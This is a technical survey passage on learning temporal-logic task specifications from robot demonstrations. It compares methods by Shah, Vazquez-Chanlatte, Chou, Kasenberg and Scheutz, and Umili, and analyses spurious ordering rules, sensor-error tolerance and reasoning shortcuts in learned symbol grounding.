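The printed setting is ε = 4 × log(2) × M, where M is the largest number of clauses the formula could have. For the dinner table, M is 1 + 8 + 28 = 37, so ε is about 103. Both the likelihood formula and a poster about the work by Shah and colleagues use ε as the weight of a demonstration that violates the formula. A demonstration that satisfies a formula with N clauses has a weight of 2^N. These weights can't be meant literally, because a demonstration would then count for more by violating a formula with six or fewer clauses than by satisfying it.

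ε is more naturally read as a penalty on a logarithmic scale, so a violation has the weight 2^−148. Shah and colleagues say they chose ε so that one violating demonstration would cancel the contribution of four satisfying ones. This description is also ambiguous, because the contribution could be the credit that the four demonstrations give to the disputed clause or to the entire formula.

The table applies each reading to the fork rule, assuming that all 71 demonstrations satisfy the 12 true clauses. It leaves out the prior.

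| Reading of the penalty | Odds for the fork rule after 71 demonstrations | Formula favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Printed ε is the weight of a violation | About 2^46 to 1 in favour | With the fork rule |
| Printed ε is a penalty on the log scale | 2^573 to 1 against | True formula |
| One violation cancels four doublings of the disputed clause | 2^51 to 1 in favour | With the fork rule |
| One violation cancels the credit of four demonstrations for the whole formula | 2^189 to 1 against | True formula |

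The reported result with prior 3 agrees with the first and third readings, but it doesn't show which reading the program used, because the sampler could have missed a better formula. The program collects only 10,000 samples from the about 2.4 billion formulas that prior 3 allows for this task.

The published priors also don't explain why prior 3 produced the fork rule while prior 2 ranked the truth so highly. Both favour the true set of orders over the set with the fork rule, prior 2 by 18 to 7 and prior 3 by 10 to 1. These ratios are tiny compared with the odds in the table, and prior 3 favours the true set more strongly even though it produced the error.

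Even without these uncertainties, the penalty is hard to set. If it is mild, the many demonstrations that fit a frequent coincidence can outweigh the counterexamples, but if it is severe, a single careless demonstration or labelling mistake can eliminate a rule that matters, such as the order of the plates.

### When extra orders do harm

Shah and colleagues classify the learned orders as correct, incorrect (reversing a true order), or extra. They write in both papers that extra orders "over-constrain the problem, but do not induce incorrect behaviors".

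Learning an extra clause can be harmless. If the learned formula consists of the true clauses plus one more, every trace that satisfies it also satisfies the true formula. For example, a robot that always places the fork before the spoon still sets the table correctly, even if the order doesn't matter. This argument applies only if the rest of the formula is right, the robot satisfies the whole formula, and the true formula includes everything anyone cares about.

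When the robot has to place both pieces anyway, the fork rule mainly reduces flexibility. With all eight pieces on the table, 6,720 placement orders respect the rule about the plates and bowl, and the fork rule forbids half of them. That hardly matters if the software only has to produce one acceptable table setting. But a monitor using the same formula would reject half of the correct placement orders, including four that participants demonstrated as examples of good work.

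A needless waypoint does more harm, because (not mug) U window adds a detour to every trip. The detour satisfies the formula, which has no clause about time or battery charge. In an emergency, a sequence of actions that satisfies the formula can still come too late. The detour can also be unsafe. If the floor by the window is wet and no proposition describes wet floors, the planner cannot take the hazard into account. If the formula does contain G(not wet), the planner finds no valid plan. A planner designed to break as few clauses as possible could then have to choose between breaking a false ordering constraint and breaking a real safety constraint, and nothing in the formula marks which one is false.

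An extra ordering constraint sometimes makes a feasible task impossible. *Learning Temporal Task Models from Human Bimanual Demonstrations* (Dreher and Asfour) describes a humanoid robot that could not at first find a box of cereal bars while clearing up a kitchen. The robot dropped its original plan and handled the objects in an order that no demonstration had shown. It could not have done this if it had learned a rule that the box comes first.

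Shah and colleagues' conditions partly protect against this problem, but only if the designer anticipates it. If the designer supplies a proposition for "the window is accessible" and attaches it to the visit, a blocked window makes the order clause automatically true, and the robot can continue. In the dinner-table study, the conditions were set before each demonstration and stayed constant during it, so they would not have reflected an obstacle that appeared halfway through.

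### Relaxing the order as demonstrations accumulate

Robotics researchers had met this problem before Shah and colleagues' work. Ekvall and Kragić (2008), in *Robot Learning from Demonstration*, note that a robot setting a table may be unable to repeat the demonstrated order because the world has changed. They want it to learn the goal and plan its own way there, subject to any constraints that the teacher states or the robot identifies from several demonstrations. For example, the main plate has to go under the soup plate, according to a project page from KTH, the Swedish university where they worked.

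*Incremental Learning of Tasks From User Demonstrations, Past Experiences, and Vocal Comments* (Pardowitz, Knoop and colleagues, 2007) describes a simple procedure for finding such constraints. It represents a task as a precedence graph, whose arrows show which subtasks must come before which others. After the first demonstration, the graph contains every ordering that the demonstration followed. After each further demonstration, the learner keeps only the orderings that the new one also followed. The new set is therefore R ∩ R′, where R is the old set and R′ contains all the orderings in the new demonstration.

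They tried this on a table setting with a plate, a fork and a cup, where no order was necessary.

| Demonstration | Order shown | Orders still in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plate, fork, cup | Plate before fork, plate before cup, fork before cup |
| 2 | Plate, fork, cup | The same three |
| 3 | Fork, plate, cup | Plate before cup, fork before cup |
| 4 | Cup, fork, plate | None |

The second demonstration removed no false orders because it repeated the first. They disappeared only when the user did something different, and removing them took two well-chosen variations. Under the size principle, the second demonstration would have made things worse by doubling the weight of all three false orders.

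Pardowitz and colleagues start with the strictest graph because a household robot may have to perform a task after seeing it once, and repeating the demonstrated order is safer than guessing which parts are optional. If the robot later turns out to be too rigid, the user can give another demonstration. They also note that removing false orders lets the robot choose a sequence that saves time, energy or distance. This approach depends on the user noticing the rigidity and knowing what kind of demonstration would correct it.

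In the dinner table example, this procedure would have deleted the fork rule at the first of the four counterexamples. It would also delete a true order after one mistake. Dreher and Asfour raise this objection to both earlier methods, which they describe as removing any order that a demonstration contradicts. They argue that such methods need perfect data, because a contradiction may come from a demonstrator's mistake or an error in processing the recording. Their own model counts how often each temporal relation occurs between two actions and uses the counts to infer which relations are genuine.

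For tasks that need two hands, *Unified Learning of Temporal Task Structure and Action Timing* (Dreher, Dormanns and colleagues, 2026) scores how strongly the demonstrations support each of 13 possible relations between two actions, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". A search then finds every way to assign one relation to each pair of actions without contradiction, and ranks the results. If some people put the fork first and others the spoon, the learner can keep both arrangements as alternative ways to do the task, so it need not treat the less common order as an error or as disproof of the more common one. But when every demonstration shows the same order, the learner has only one arrangement to keep, and scoring the relations more carefully cannot supply an alternative that nobody demonstrated.

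### When the counterexample looks like a faulty sensor

A demonstrator eventually takes the mug straight to the sink, producing the trace {}, {mug}, {mug, sink}. This trace violates (not mug) U window, so it should eliminate the rule, unless the robot did pass the window and the detector missed it.

Fahim and colleagues' 2026 method, designed for errors of this kind, lets the learner correct up to k truth values in each trace. A formula fits a successful demonstration if the recorded trace or a permitted correction of it satisfies the formula, and fits a failed one if at least one of these violates it. The learner looks for the smallest formula that fits the traces, and may leave a fraction κ of them unexplained.

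Even with k = 1, the counterexample no longer refutes the rule. Changing *window* from false to true at the first step gives {window}, {mug}, {mug, sink}, which satisfies the rule. The same kind of change works for any order clause and any trace, because (not b) U a is true whenever a is true at the first step. So if the learner may correct any one value, no single successful demonstration can refute an order clause. Repeating the direct trip doesn't help, because the learner may correct one value in each recording.

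The second allowance can also let a learner dismiss counterexamples, but here repeating them does help, because it increases the share of unexplained traces. Fahim and colleagues used values of κ between 0.14 and 0.25. At 0.14, a learner could ignore nine of 71 traces, including all four that broke the fork rule.

The learner can accept a false rule without preferring it. It searches for the smallest formula, which counts against adding an order clause that doesn't help separate successes from failures. The false rule becomes a risk when it separates them with a shorter formula than the true rule does.

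Suppose the successes are the two original kitchen demonstrations and the direct trip. The failures are {sink}, {mug}, where the robot visits the sink before it has the mug, and {mug, red}, {}, {}, where it never reaches the sink. If the learner may correct one value of *window* in each trace, the formula *window*, which only requires the robot to start at the window, fits every trace. The second demonstration already starts there, one correction puts the robot there in each of the other two successes, and the failures need no correction. No other single proposition fits, so the smallest formula includes neither the mug nor the sink. Without corrections, the first demonstration would rule out *window*, and the direct trip would rule out F window.

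The method lets a user require certain propositions to appear in the formula. Requiring *mug* and *sink* would rule out a formula that contains only *window*. Fahim and colleagues used such requirements in their experiments, where they altered one proposition within a limited stretch of each trace.

Their results show that allowing for sensor errors does not remove misleading regularities. In one test, the true rule was that the air conditioning must come on one step after a room is both occupied and hot. In three of four variations, their method learned that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. This reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature condition. They still found their formulas closer to the truth than those from the other methods they compared, but describe the results as preliminary.

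Whether the direct trip refutes the window rule depends largely on which detector readings the learner may correct. If it may correct only readings from detectors with a known fault, and the window detector is reliable, it cannot change the trace to place the robot at the window. The direct trip then still refutes the rule, unless κ lets the learner set that trace aside.

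## Can the demonstrator's purpose reveal which proposition matters?

A feature of a demonstration is evidence of intent only if it would be unlikely without that intent. The window is on the way from the dock to the cupboard, so passing it reveals little about the task. If the window were across the room and the demonstrator went there before coming back for the mug, the visit would probably matter.

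The strength of the evidence is the probability of the feature if the task requires it, divided by its probability if the task doesn't. The second probability is harder to estimate because it depends on what the demonstrator would otherwise have done. The dinner-table method of Shah and colleagues in effect sets this probability to one half for every clause, while other methods estimate it from a model of the environment.

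### How often would random actions satisfy the rule?

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) compare the demonstrator with an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. Following the principle of maximum entropy, they assume as little as possible about the demonstrator's behavior beyond how often it satisfies the specification.

For a specification φ, let s be the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy it, and let r be the probability that random actions would satisfy it. The posterior probability of φ is then approximately proportional to

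exp(n × [s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))])

if s is at least r, and is zero otherwise. The expression in square brackets is the information gain over random actions. The cut-off reflects an assumption that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. Without it, a specification and its negation would score the same.

If every demonstration satisfies φ, the expression reduces to (1/r)^n. Adding a clause that every demonstration also satisfies lowers the probability r to qr, where q is the share of successful random runs that satisfy the clause. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the longer formula by 1/q. The table shows this calculation for a rule that requires a waypoint.

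| Successful random runs that also visit the waypoint | Factor per demonstration | Factor after ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | About 9 |
| 1% | 100 | 10^20 |

The dinner-table method's fixed doubling would give both waypoints a factor of 1,024. The maximum-entropy method gives much less weight to the waypoint that random agents usually visit anyway.

It still gives that waypoint some credit. Because q can't exceed 1, a clause that every demonstration satisfies can't lower a formula's score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove more generally that when one specification is stricter than another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter one scores at least as well. With enough demonstrations, even the common waypoint becomes a rule unless a prior or a restricted list of candidates excludes it.

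They tested the method on a grid with chargers, lava, water and drying tiles. The robot already had two requirements, to reach a charger and to avoid lava. The program used five demonstrations to search 930 candidate specifications and found exactly the missing requirement, that a robot that has been in water must dry off before recharging. The search took about 95 seconds.

This version has trouble when actions have uncertain results. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, explain that its predicted agent chooses actions as if it knew future states, so it is too optimistic about slips. In their revision, the agent's choices depend only on what has happened so far.

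They tested the revision on a similar grid, where the robot slipped to the left with probability 1/32. One of the six demonstrations failed because of repeated slips, and the learner's data did not identify which one. The table shows the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under several specifications, relative to random actions.

| Specification | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
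| Eventually recharge | 5 |
| Recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three requirements (the true task) | 27 |

The true task made the demonstrations about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up did. The effect of a clause on the score also depended on the rest of the formula. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowered the score by 1, but adding it to "recharge, but not while wet" raised the score by 12. A learner that judged each proposition separately would have dropped lava avoidance, which was a real requirement.

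Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open which specifications to score and what prior to give them, though they consider a good prior essential to avoid overfitting. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. (2021) address the choice of specifications by combining a maximum-entropy planner with an algorithm that learns automata from labelled examples, so they can search very large classes of automata instead of a short list of formulas. Their tests used only a few predefined propositions, and they leave larger sets to future work.

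### Would a cheaper trip have been enough?

Chou and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is trying to keep some quantity low, such as path length, while satisfying the formula. Each proposition corresponds to a region of space, such as a box around the window, and the learner may have to find the region's boundaries as well as the formula. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) gives a longer account of the method with fuller proofs.

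To find the boundaries, the method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for whether a solution to a constrained problem is locally optimal. Let c be the cost and g(x) ≤ 0 a constraint on the path x. In the simplest case, the conditions are:

- g(x) ≤ 0, so the path obeys the constraint;
- ∇c + λ∇g = 0 for some λ ≥ 0, so no small change can lower the cost without breaking the constraint;
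- λg(x) = 0, so the constraint can affect the path only where the path touches its boundary.

Suppose the cost is path length and the path bends at a point where no known obstacle explains it. The second condition then requires a nonzero λ, and the third requires that point to lie on the boundary of some unknown region. Where the path is straight, λ can be zero, so the conditions don't require a region there, even if the path crosses one.

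When the learner proposes a formula, a planner tests it further by looking for a trajectory that satisfies it at a cost below c(demonstration)/(1 + δ), where δ is the largest fraction by which the demonstrator's cost may exceed the minimum. If the planner finds one, the formula must be wrong, because a demonstrator with only that task would have chosen a lower-cost trajectory. The learner adds this counterexample to the list of trajectories that the formula must reject, then proposes another formula.

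In the kitchen, suppose the direct trip from the dock to the cupboard and on to the sink is 10 metres, and δ is 0.1. A demonstrator travels 14 metres to include the window. The learner rejects the formula F(mug and F sink) because it allows the 10-metre trip, which is below the threshold of 14/1.1, or about 12.7 metres. The task must have some extra requirement that explains the detour, such as a visit to the window.

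If the window is on the direct route, the demonstrated trip is 10 metres and the threshold is about 9.1 metres. No trip that short completes the task, so F(mug and F sink) and the formula with the window rule both remain candidates. The learner returns the shorter formula because it tries small formulas first. The demonstration hasn't shown that the window is irrelevant. A detour of up to a metre gives the same result, because the learner allows for that much inefficiency.

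Searching for counterexamples is slow, so Chou and colleagues first apply a weaker condition called spec-optimality. The learner takes a point where the path touches a region's boundary and checks whether dropping the requirement to visit or avoid that region there would allow a more efficient path that still satisfies the formula. If so, it rejects the formula. For example, if the demonstrator takes a less efficient path to visit both the window and the sink, the learner rejects "visit the window or the sink", because one visit would have been enough. If the demonstrations are globally optimal, this test never rejects the true formula.

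### What the optimality method guarantees and finds

The method provably returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists, under three assumptions: the planner always finds a counterexample when there is one, the demonstrations are locally optimal once the high-level choices are fixed, and the learner can express the true formula. For a fixed formula structure, the method can also identify points that are certain to lie inside or outside a region. The shortest consistent formula can still be wrong when the demonstrations fit several formulas. The planner used in the experiments also does not meet the first assumption, because its optimizer can miss a valid counterexample.

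In one experiment, the layout of a building affected what the learner could infer. A simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. In the first map, a route that visited the goal before the coffee machine would have been just as long as the correct one, so the learner did not learn that the coffee machine had to come first. In the second map, the demonstrator had to double back to reach the coffee machine before the goal. The longer route made this order learnable, and the learner got the full sequence from the two demonstrations together.

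In another experiment, two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality taught a simulated seven-joint arm to press a faucet button, grasp a cup and carry it to a customer. After the grasp, the cup's pose had to stay within set limits. Chou and colleagues included two irrelevant propositions, and both demonstrations passed through the region for one of them. Neither proposition appeared in the learned formulas, partly because the learner tried short formulas first and partly because passing through the region didn't raise the trajectory's cost. Ideally, a learner would leave out the kitchen window in the same way. The learner needed three rounds of about 30 minutes each.

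A third experiment used a simulated quadrotor that had to visit three regions while avoiding a building. From a single demonstration, the learner mistook one of the regions for the building. With two or more, it identified the building correctly, and with all four it also recovered the weights in the cost function. The mistake points to a limit of the KKT conditions, which can show where the path was constrained without showing which proposition the constraint belongs to. Chou and colleagues remove this ambiguity by supplying labels where they are available. Without labels, a detour to a cupboard in the kitchen can establish that something there mattered, but not whether it was the mug or the colour red.

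Chou and colleagues also compared their method with TeLEx, a program that looks for a formula the demonstrations satisfy as tightly as possible. On a toy problem with a known formula structure, TeLEx returned different, equally tight regions depending on where its search ended. The optimality method used the path's deviation from a straight line to narrow down the region. The comparison used only this one problem, which Chou and colleagues chose, and the demonstrator minimized path length, as their method assumes.

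### What happened and what the demonstrator expected

A demonstrator can aim for something and fail to get it. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore compare two ways of scoring a formula, one based on the states that occurred and the other on the actions the demonstrator chose.

Both scores use a violation cost, the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a trajectory for the rest to satisfy the formula. Later deletions count less. The state-based score adds up this cost for the recorded trajectories and subtracts the cost expected from a random agent. The action-based score works out which actions the demonstrator chose in each situation, calculates the expected violation cost of an agent that keeps choosing among those actions, and subtracts the random agent's cost. A low score means that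 the formula separates the demonstrator from the random agent well.

The test of both scores used a world with one good state and one bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and the other action never does. The true task is G good, which requires the good state at every step. In three demonstrations of ten actions each, the demonstrator always chose "try" and reached the good state once.

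The state-based score couldn't distinguish the true formula from G false, which no trajectory can satisfy. Of 20 searches, 18 returned only G false as the best balance of fit and simplicity, and two returned G good. With the action-based score, all 20 searches included G good among the best formulas. The demonstrator almost never reached the good state, but always chose the only action that could produce it.

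A second test used a vacuum-cleaning robot with a limited battery. The intended formula was G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which requires the robot to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. None of the 20 searches recovered it with either score. They all returned simpler formulas that mention only the clean room, such as G roomClean. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these describe the behaviour at least as well, because they lead to the same trajectories. The world was deterministic and all three demonstrations were identical, so the data couldn't show whether vacuuming was required or just the way to get the room clean.

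Actions help most when chance can make the outcome differ from what the demonstrator was trying to do. If the demonstrator reaches for a mug and accidentally knocks over a spoon, the actions can show that the spoon was not the aim. In a kitchen where every grasp succeeds and the demonstrator always ends up with a red mug, an action-based score does not help separate *mug* from *red*.

### The wrong baseline mistakes competence for intent

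Both the maximum-entropy methods and Kasenberg and Scheutz's scores compare the demonstrator with random behaviour. People fetching a mug don't move randomly, even when they don't care about the window. The table uses made-up percentages to show how much this can matter. The last two columns give the factor by which one demonstration that visits the window first should multiply the odds of a window rule.

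| Position of the window | Successful random agents that visit it first | Efficient demonstrators without the rule who visit it first | Factor with a random baseline | Factor with an efficient baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the direct route across an open room | 80% | 100% | 1.25 | 1 |
| In a narrow passage that is the shortest route | 1% | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| In a far corner | 1% | 1% | 100 | 100 |

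The random baseline gives the same factor to the narrow passage and the far corner. But only the trip to the far corner is evidence of a rule, because anyone in a hurry uses the passage every time, even though random agents seldom find it. The same error can affect other propositions that describe competent movement. Random agents rarely move in straight lines or finish quickly, so a learner with propositions for these features could mistake them for requirements.

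The maximum-entropy model gives its agent a goal but no reason to prefer a short route to it. Among the ways of completing the task, the agent favours those that random actions would be likely to produce. Given enough time, a random walk in a closed room will probably visit the window even if no rule requires it, so a "visit the window" clause gets less credit as the time limit grows.

An efficient baseline avoids these problems only if the learner has the right cost function. If the learner assumes that the demonstrator minimizes distance, but the demonstrator takes a longer route because the floor is smoother there, the learner can mistake this preference for a rule requiring a waypoint. Chou and colleagues' method can learn the cost function along with the formula, as it did for the quadrotor, but then a detour might reflect either a requirement or a cost that the learner hasn't identified.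 In general, the method also loses its guarantee of finishing in finite time when the cost function is unknown.

### Free habits and inseparable colours

Placing the fork before the spoon takes about as much effort as the reverse. A formula without that order therefore permits no way to set the table with less effort, so the optimality method provides no evidence for or against the rule. The method would leave the rule out only because the formula is shorter without it.

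The random-baseline methods can favour the habit. If half of successful random runs place the fork first, then q is 1/2, and the maximum-entropy method doubles the odds of the fork rule with each demonstration, just as the size principle did. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's approach, the fork rule would make random behaviour look worse without making the demonstrations look worse, so the formula would fit better but be longer. They let the designer choose between fit and simplicity.

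Exceptions count heavily in the maximum-entropy method, however. Suppose all 71 dinner tables had both pieces, and every demonstration satisfied the true formula, but four broke the fork rule. The posterior above would favour the fork rule only if random actions set the table correctly more than about once in 2,350 attempts. A random arm would almost certainly succeed less often than that, so the posterior would favour the true formula. To keep the fork rule, the learner would have to treat four correctly set tables as failures, and failures would be very unlikely to satisfy every other requirement. Without any exceptions, the doubling would continue.

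For colour, the answer depends on what else was in the kitchen. *Mug* and *red* can be true at exactly the same times in the demonstrations even if the room contains a red bowl the demonstrator never touched. If the bowl was closer than the mug, F(red and F sink) would have allowed a shorter trip, and the optimality method can reject that formula. If the bowl and the mug were equally easy to reach, the optimality method can't separate the two formulas, but the maximum-entropy method can. Random actions would satisfy the *red* formula about twice as often as the *mug* formula, so each demonstration would roughly double the odds in favour of *mug*.

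The learner can use this evidence only if its model of the room includes the untouched bowl and labels it correctly. If every mug in the room is red and nothing else is, the two formulas permit the same trips. They have the same minimum cost, the same probability under random actions and the same violation costs, so all three methods score the formulas equally, however well the methods model the demonstrator.

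Choosing between explanations that fit the demonstrations equally well requires information from outside the demonstrations, such as the teacher's answers in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. A teacher can judge an imagined trip with a blue mug even if the kitchen has never contained one.

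## What if the propositions themselves are learned from images?

The examples so far assumed a correct labelling function, but a robot with a camera may have to learn its detectors from images. If the "mug" detector responds to red, the formula F(mug and F sink) is correct as written, but the robot behaves as though it were F(red and F sink). Reading the formula does not reveal this error, which would be visible if the learned formula itself contained "red".

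A symbol's grounding is the link between the symbol in a formula and the states or images it is meant to describe. *GinSign* (2025) points out that testing a formula against a system requires first linking the formula's propositions to conditions on the system's states.

### Learning what symbols mean from a formula

Labelling individual images is expensive, so some methods train detectors with labels for whole sequences. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) describes training a network on sequences of images, each with a single label for whether the sequence satisfies a known formula. The network predicts which propositions hold in each image, and training adjusts the network when applying the formula to those predictions gives the wrong label.

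Their example is a factory with four activities (cutting, welding, inspecting and packaging) and a rule that packaging must wait for inspection. The rule mentions neither cutting nor welding, so a network that swaps the two still classifies every sequence correctly, no matter how many it is given.

This swap is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong grounding under which the formula still agrees with all the data. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops the car at the right times. But an ambulance that reuses the network with a rule allowing it to pass red lights in an emergency may drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.

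### Neural Reward Machines

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, use this kind of training in reinforcement learning. Their agent knows the task's formula but not what its symbols look like. The system works in three steps:

1. A network converts each image into a probability for each symbol.
2. An automaton built from the formula processes these probabilities. Because the symbols are uncertain, it keeps a probability for each of its stages.
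3. Each stage has a reward, so the automaton predicts the rewards for the episode. Training compares them with the rewards the agent received and adjusts the network, leaving the automaton fixed.

The update in the second step is

q(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) × q(t − 1)Mᵢ

where q(t) lists the stage probabilities at step t, pᵢ(t) is the probability of symbol i, and the matrix Mᵢ describes how symbol i changes the stage. Suppose the task is to visit A and then B. If the network gives the first image a 0.7 probability of A and the second a 0.9 probability of B, the probability that the task is complete is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the agent received the reward for completion, training raises both probabilities, and if not, it lowers them.

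The agent chooses its actions using the current image and the estimated stage. Its experience then provides more training data for the network, which Umili and colleagues updated every 120 episodes.

They found that the network learned little from a reward given only on completion. When the task is to visit three places in any order, success indicates only that the last image showed one of the three. They therefore based the reward at each step on how close the automaton was to completion.

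Demonstrations usually come without such rewards. If they all succeed and several propositions can be true at once, a network can label every image with both *mug* and *sink*. The formula F(mug and F sink) is then true of every recording, just as the formula "true" is.

The experiments used a grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The agent received either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 image. Umili and colleagues compared their method with a recurrent network that was not given the formula and with a reward machine that was given the correct labelling function. Their method's rewards fell between those of the other two, usually close to the reward machine's. The comparison measured rewards rather than the accuracy of the symbols, so it would not have revealed a shortcut that left the rewards unchanged.

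### Counting the possible renamings

Suppose there are five symbols, A to E, and exactly one is true at each step. A map assigns each true symbol the symbol the network outputs for it. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 maps, including the correct one, which leaves every symbol unchanged. A map preserves the task if replacing the true symbols with the network's outputs does not change the verdict on any trace.

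If the task is to visit A, B and C in any order, the network can permute these three symbols in 6 ways. It cannot merge two of them, because a successful trace A, B, C would then appear to miss a place. It must report D and E each as either D or E, which gives 4 choices. If it reported D as A, for example, and read B and C correctly, the trace D, B, C would wrongly count as a success. So 6 × 4 = 24 maps preserve the task.

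If the task is A, then B, then C, the network must read all three correctly, or it would reject the trace A, B, C. That leaves 4 choices for D and E, so only 4 maps preserve the task.

More generally, if the task names k of n symbols and allows them in any order, k! × (n − k)^(n − k) maps preserve it (taking 0⁰ as 1). If the task requires a particular order, the number is (n − k)^(n − k), so when it names four of five symbols, only the correct map remains.

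Umili and colleagues counted the maps for eight formulas. Following an earlier definition, they call a symbol ungroundable if some map that preserves the task changes it. The last column of the table follows from the reasoning above.

| Task | Maps that preserve it | Groundable symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A and B | 54 | None |
| Visit A, B and C | 24 | None |
| A, then B | 27 | A, B |
| A, then B; also visit C | 4 | A, B, C |
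| Visit A and B; avoid C | 8 | C |
| Visit A and B; avoid C and D | 8 | E |
| A, then B; avoid C | 4 | A, B, C |
| A, then B; avoid C and D | 4 | A, B, E |

Each formula leaves at least two symbols ungroundable. A symbol can be groundable even if the formula never mentions it. In the sixth task, E is the only symbol that neither helps nor violates the task, so no other symbol can take its place.

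These shortcuts do no harm while the agent performs only the task it was trained on. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, an agent must reach the pickaxe and the gem before the door. It can swap the names of the first two without losing reward, but the swap can cause errors in another task that needs only the gem.

Andreoni and colleagues give the formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1 instead of building an automaton, so training scales better. Their method does not remove the shortcuts counted here. Marconato and colleagues explain that methods using the same formula share all the shortcuts that consistently replace one reading with another.

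### Searching for shortcuts that no data can remove

Umili and colleagues also provide an algorithm that lists task-preserving maps, which they call unremovable reasoning shortcuts. Listing them is difficult because there are infinitely many traces to check.

The algorithm starts with every map and every trace of length one. It discards a map if the automaton gives different outputs for a trace and its renamed version. It then makes the traces one step longer and checks the remaining maps again. Longer traces can eliminate maps but never bring one back. Two rules keep the traces from growing unnecessarily:

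- If a trace and its renamed version have both reached stages that the automaton can never leave, the algorithm stops extending them, because nothing later can change their outputs.
- If adding a symbol leaves the automaton in the same stage for both versions, the algorithm skips that extension.

The search ends when no trace can grow. On the four formulas without avoidance, it took 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 434.6 seconds for a method that tested every map for logical equivalence. On the four with avoidance, it took 0.2 seconds, compared with 399.7.

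The stopping rules work for tasks that make progress and then end. They would not stop the search for G(mug → F sink), whose automaton can keep alternating between "waiting for the sink" and "not waiting". Recording which pairs of stages the search has already reached would fix this, because there are finitely many pairs.

The number of maps is a harder problem because the algorithm still starts with all of them, and ten symbols have 10 billion. Kitchen propositions can also be true together, which breaks the assumption of one symbol per step. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) note in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* that treating each combination as a new symbol restores the assumption. But four propositions then become 16 symbols, with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ maps. For large problems outside temporal logic, Marconato and colleagues describe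 a tool, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts without listing them.

### Symmetry in the formula and gaps in the data

Other shortcuts remain possible only because the training data are limited. Suppose every training sequence is a successful trip through A, B and C in that order, and D and E never appear. The network can then assign any labels to D and E, which gives 25 choices instead of 4.

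| Known task | Maps that fit the demonstrations | Maps that fit every possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A, B and C in any order | 150 | 24 |
| A, then B, then C | 25 | 4 |

More varied data can remove 126 of the maps in the first row and 21 in the second. For example, if the task is to visit A, then B, then C, a failed trip through D, B and C eliminates the maps that label D as A and label B and C correctly. In the any-order task, no recording can remove the permutations of A, B and C, because the formula is symmetric in the three symbols.

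A required order therefore helps the network learn what the symbols mean, although an accidental order can mislead a formula learner. These effects can combine. Suppose the true task allows any order, but the formula learner sees only A, B, C and turns that order into a rule. A network trained with this false rule will still learn A, B and C correctly from those recordings, because the rule breaks the symmetry between them. If a successful trip through B, A and C is then added, no renaming of the symbols can make both trips satisfy the rule. Training then pushes the network to misread images to fit the false rule.

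The detector that responds to red is a shortcut caused by limited data. If mugs are the only red objects in the recordings, it gives the same readings as a correct mug detector. Formula learning has the same ambiguity between *mug* and *red*, but here the ambiguity is between two possible meanings of the symbol *mug*.

The detector may still learn the wrong meaning after training rules out "red". A recording of a successful blue mug delivery leaves "red or mug" possible, and a recording of a failed red bowl delivery leaves "red mug" possible, so training needs both.

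The renaming count cannot reveal this problem if colour is not among the symbols, because it assumes that the network labels every image of a mug the same way. This detector labels red and blue mugs differently. Even if only the correct map preserves the task, a detector trained on limited data can still be wrong.

### What the remedies can fix

Training on several tasks can break symmetries in a formula. In the five-symbol example, "visit A, B and C" allows 24 maps. Adding the task "A, then B" reduces the number to 4, and adding "visit D" leaves only the correct map.

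Pannacci and colleagues trained an agent on many temporal tasks at once in a grid world and a continuous navigation environment. The agent received a reward of 1 when success was certain, −1 when failure was certain and 0 otherwise. Neural Reward Machines had performed poorly with such sparse rewards when trained on single tasks. The agent trained on many tasks did almost as well as one given the correct labelling function, including on new tasks. The new tasks had the same perceptual difficulty and dynamics as the training tasks, so the experiments did not test whether the detectors would work on objects that looked different.

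The extra tasks must treat the confused symbols differently. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads handwritten digits but learns only from the results of calculations. From 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it could learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. They claim that adding the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct reading, but swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 preserves both sums and products. A third task, deciding whether the first digit is larger, would rule out that swap.

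Marconato and colleagues review several other remedies. The table shows some of them applied to two errors: swapping A and B when they play the same role in the task, and detecting red instead of mugs in a kitchen where all mugs are red and nothing else is.

| Remedy | Swapping A and B | Responding to red |
|---|---|---|
| Label individual images | Corrects the swap if the labels cover A and B | Remains unless the labelled images separate colour from shape |
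| Train on more tasks | Corrects the swap if a task treats A and B differently | Remains if every task uses the same kitchen |
| Require the symbols to contain enough information to reconstruct the image | Remains, because the swapped symbols contain the same information | Remains, because *mug* and *red* always occur together |
| Process each object separately | Remains if the formula treats the two objects alike | Remains, because colour and shape belong to the same object |

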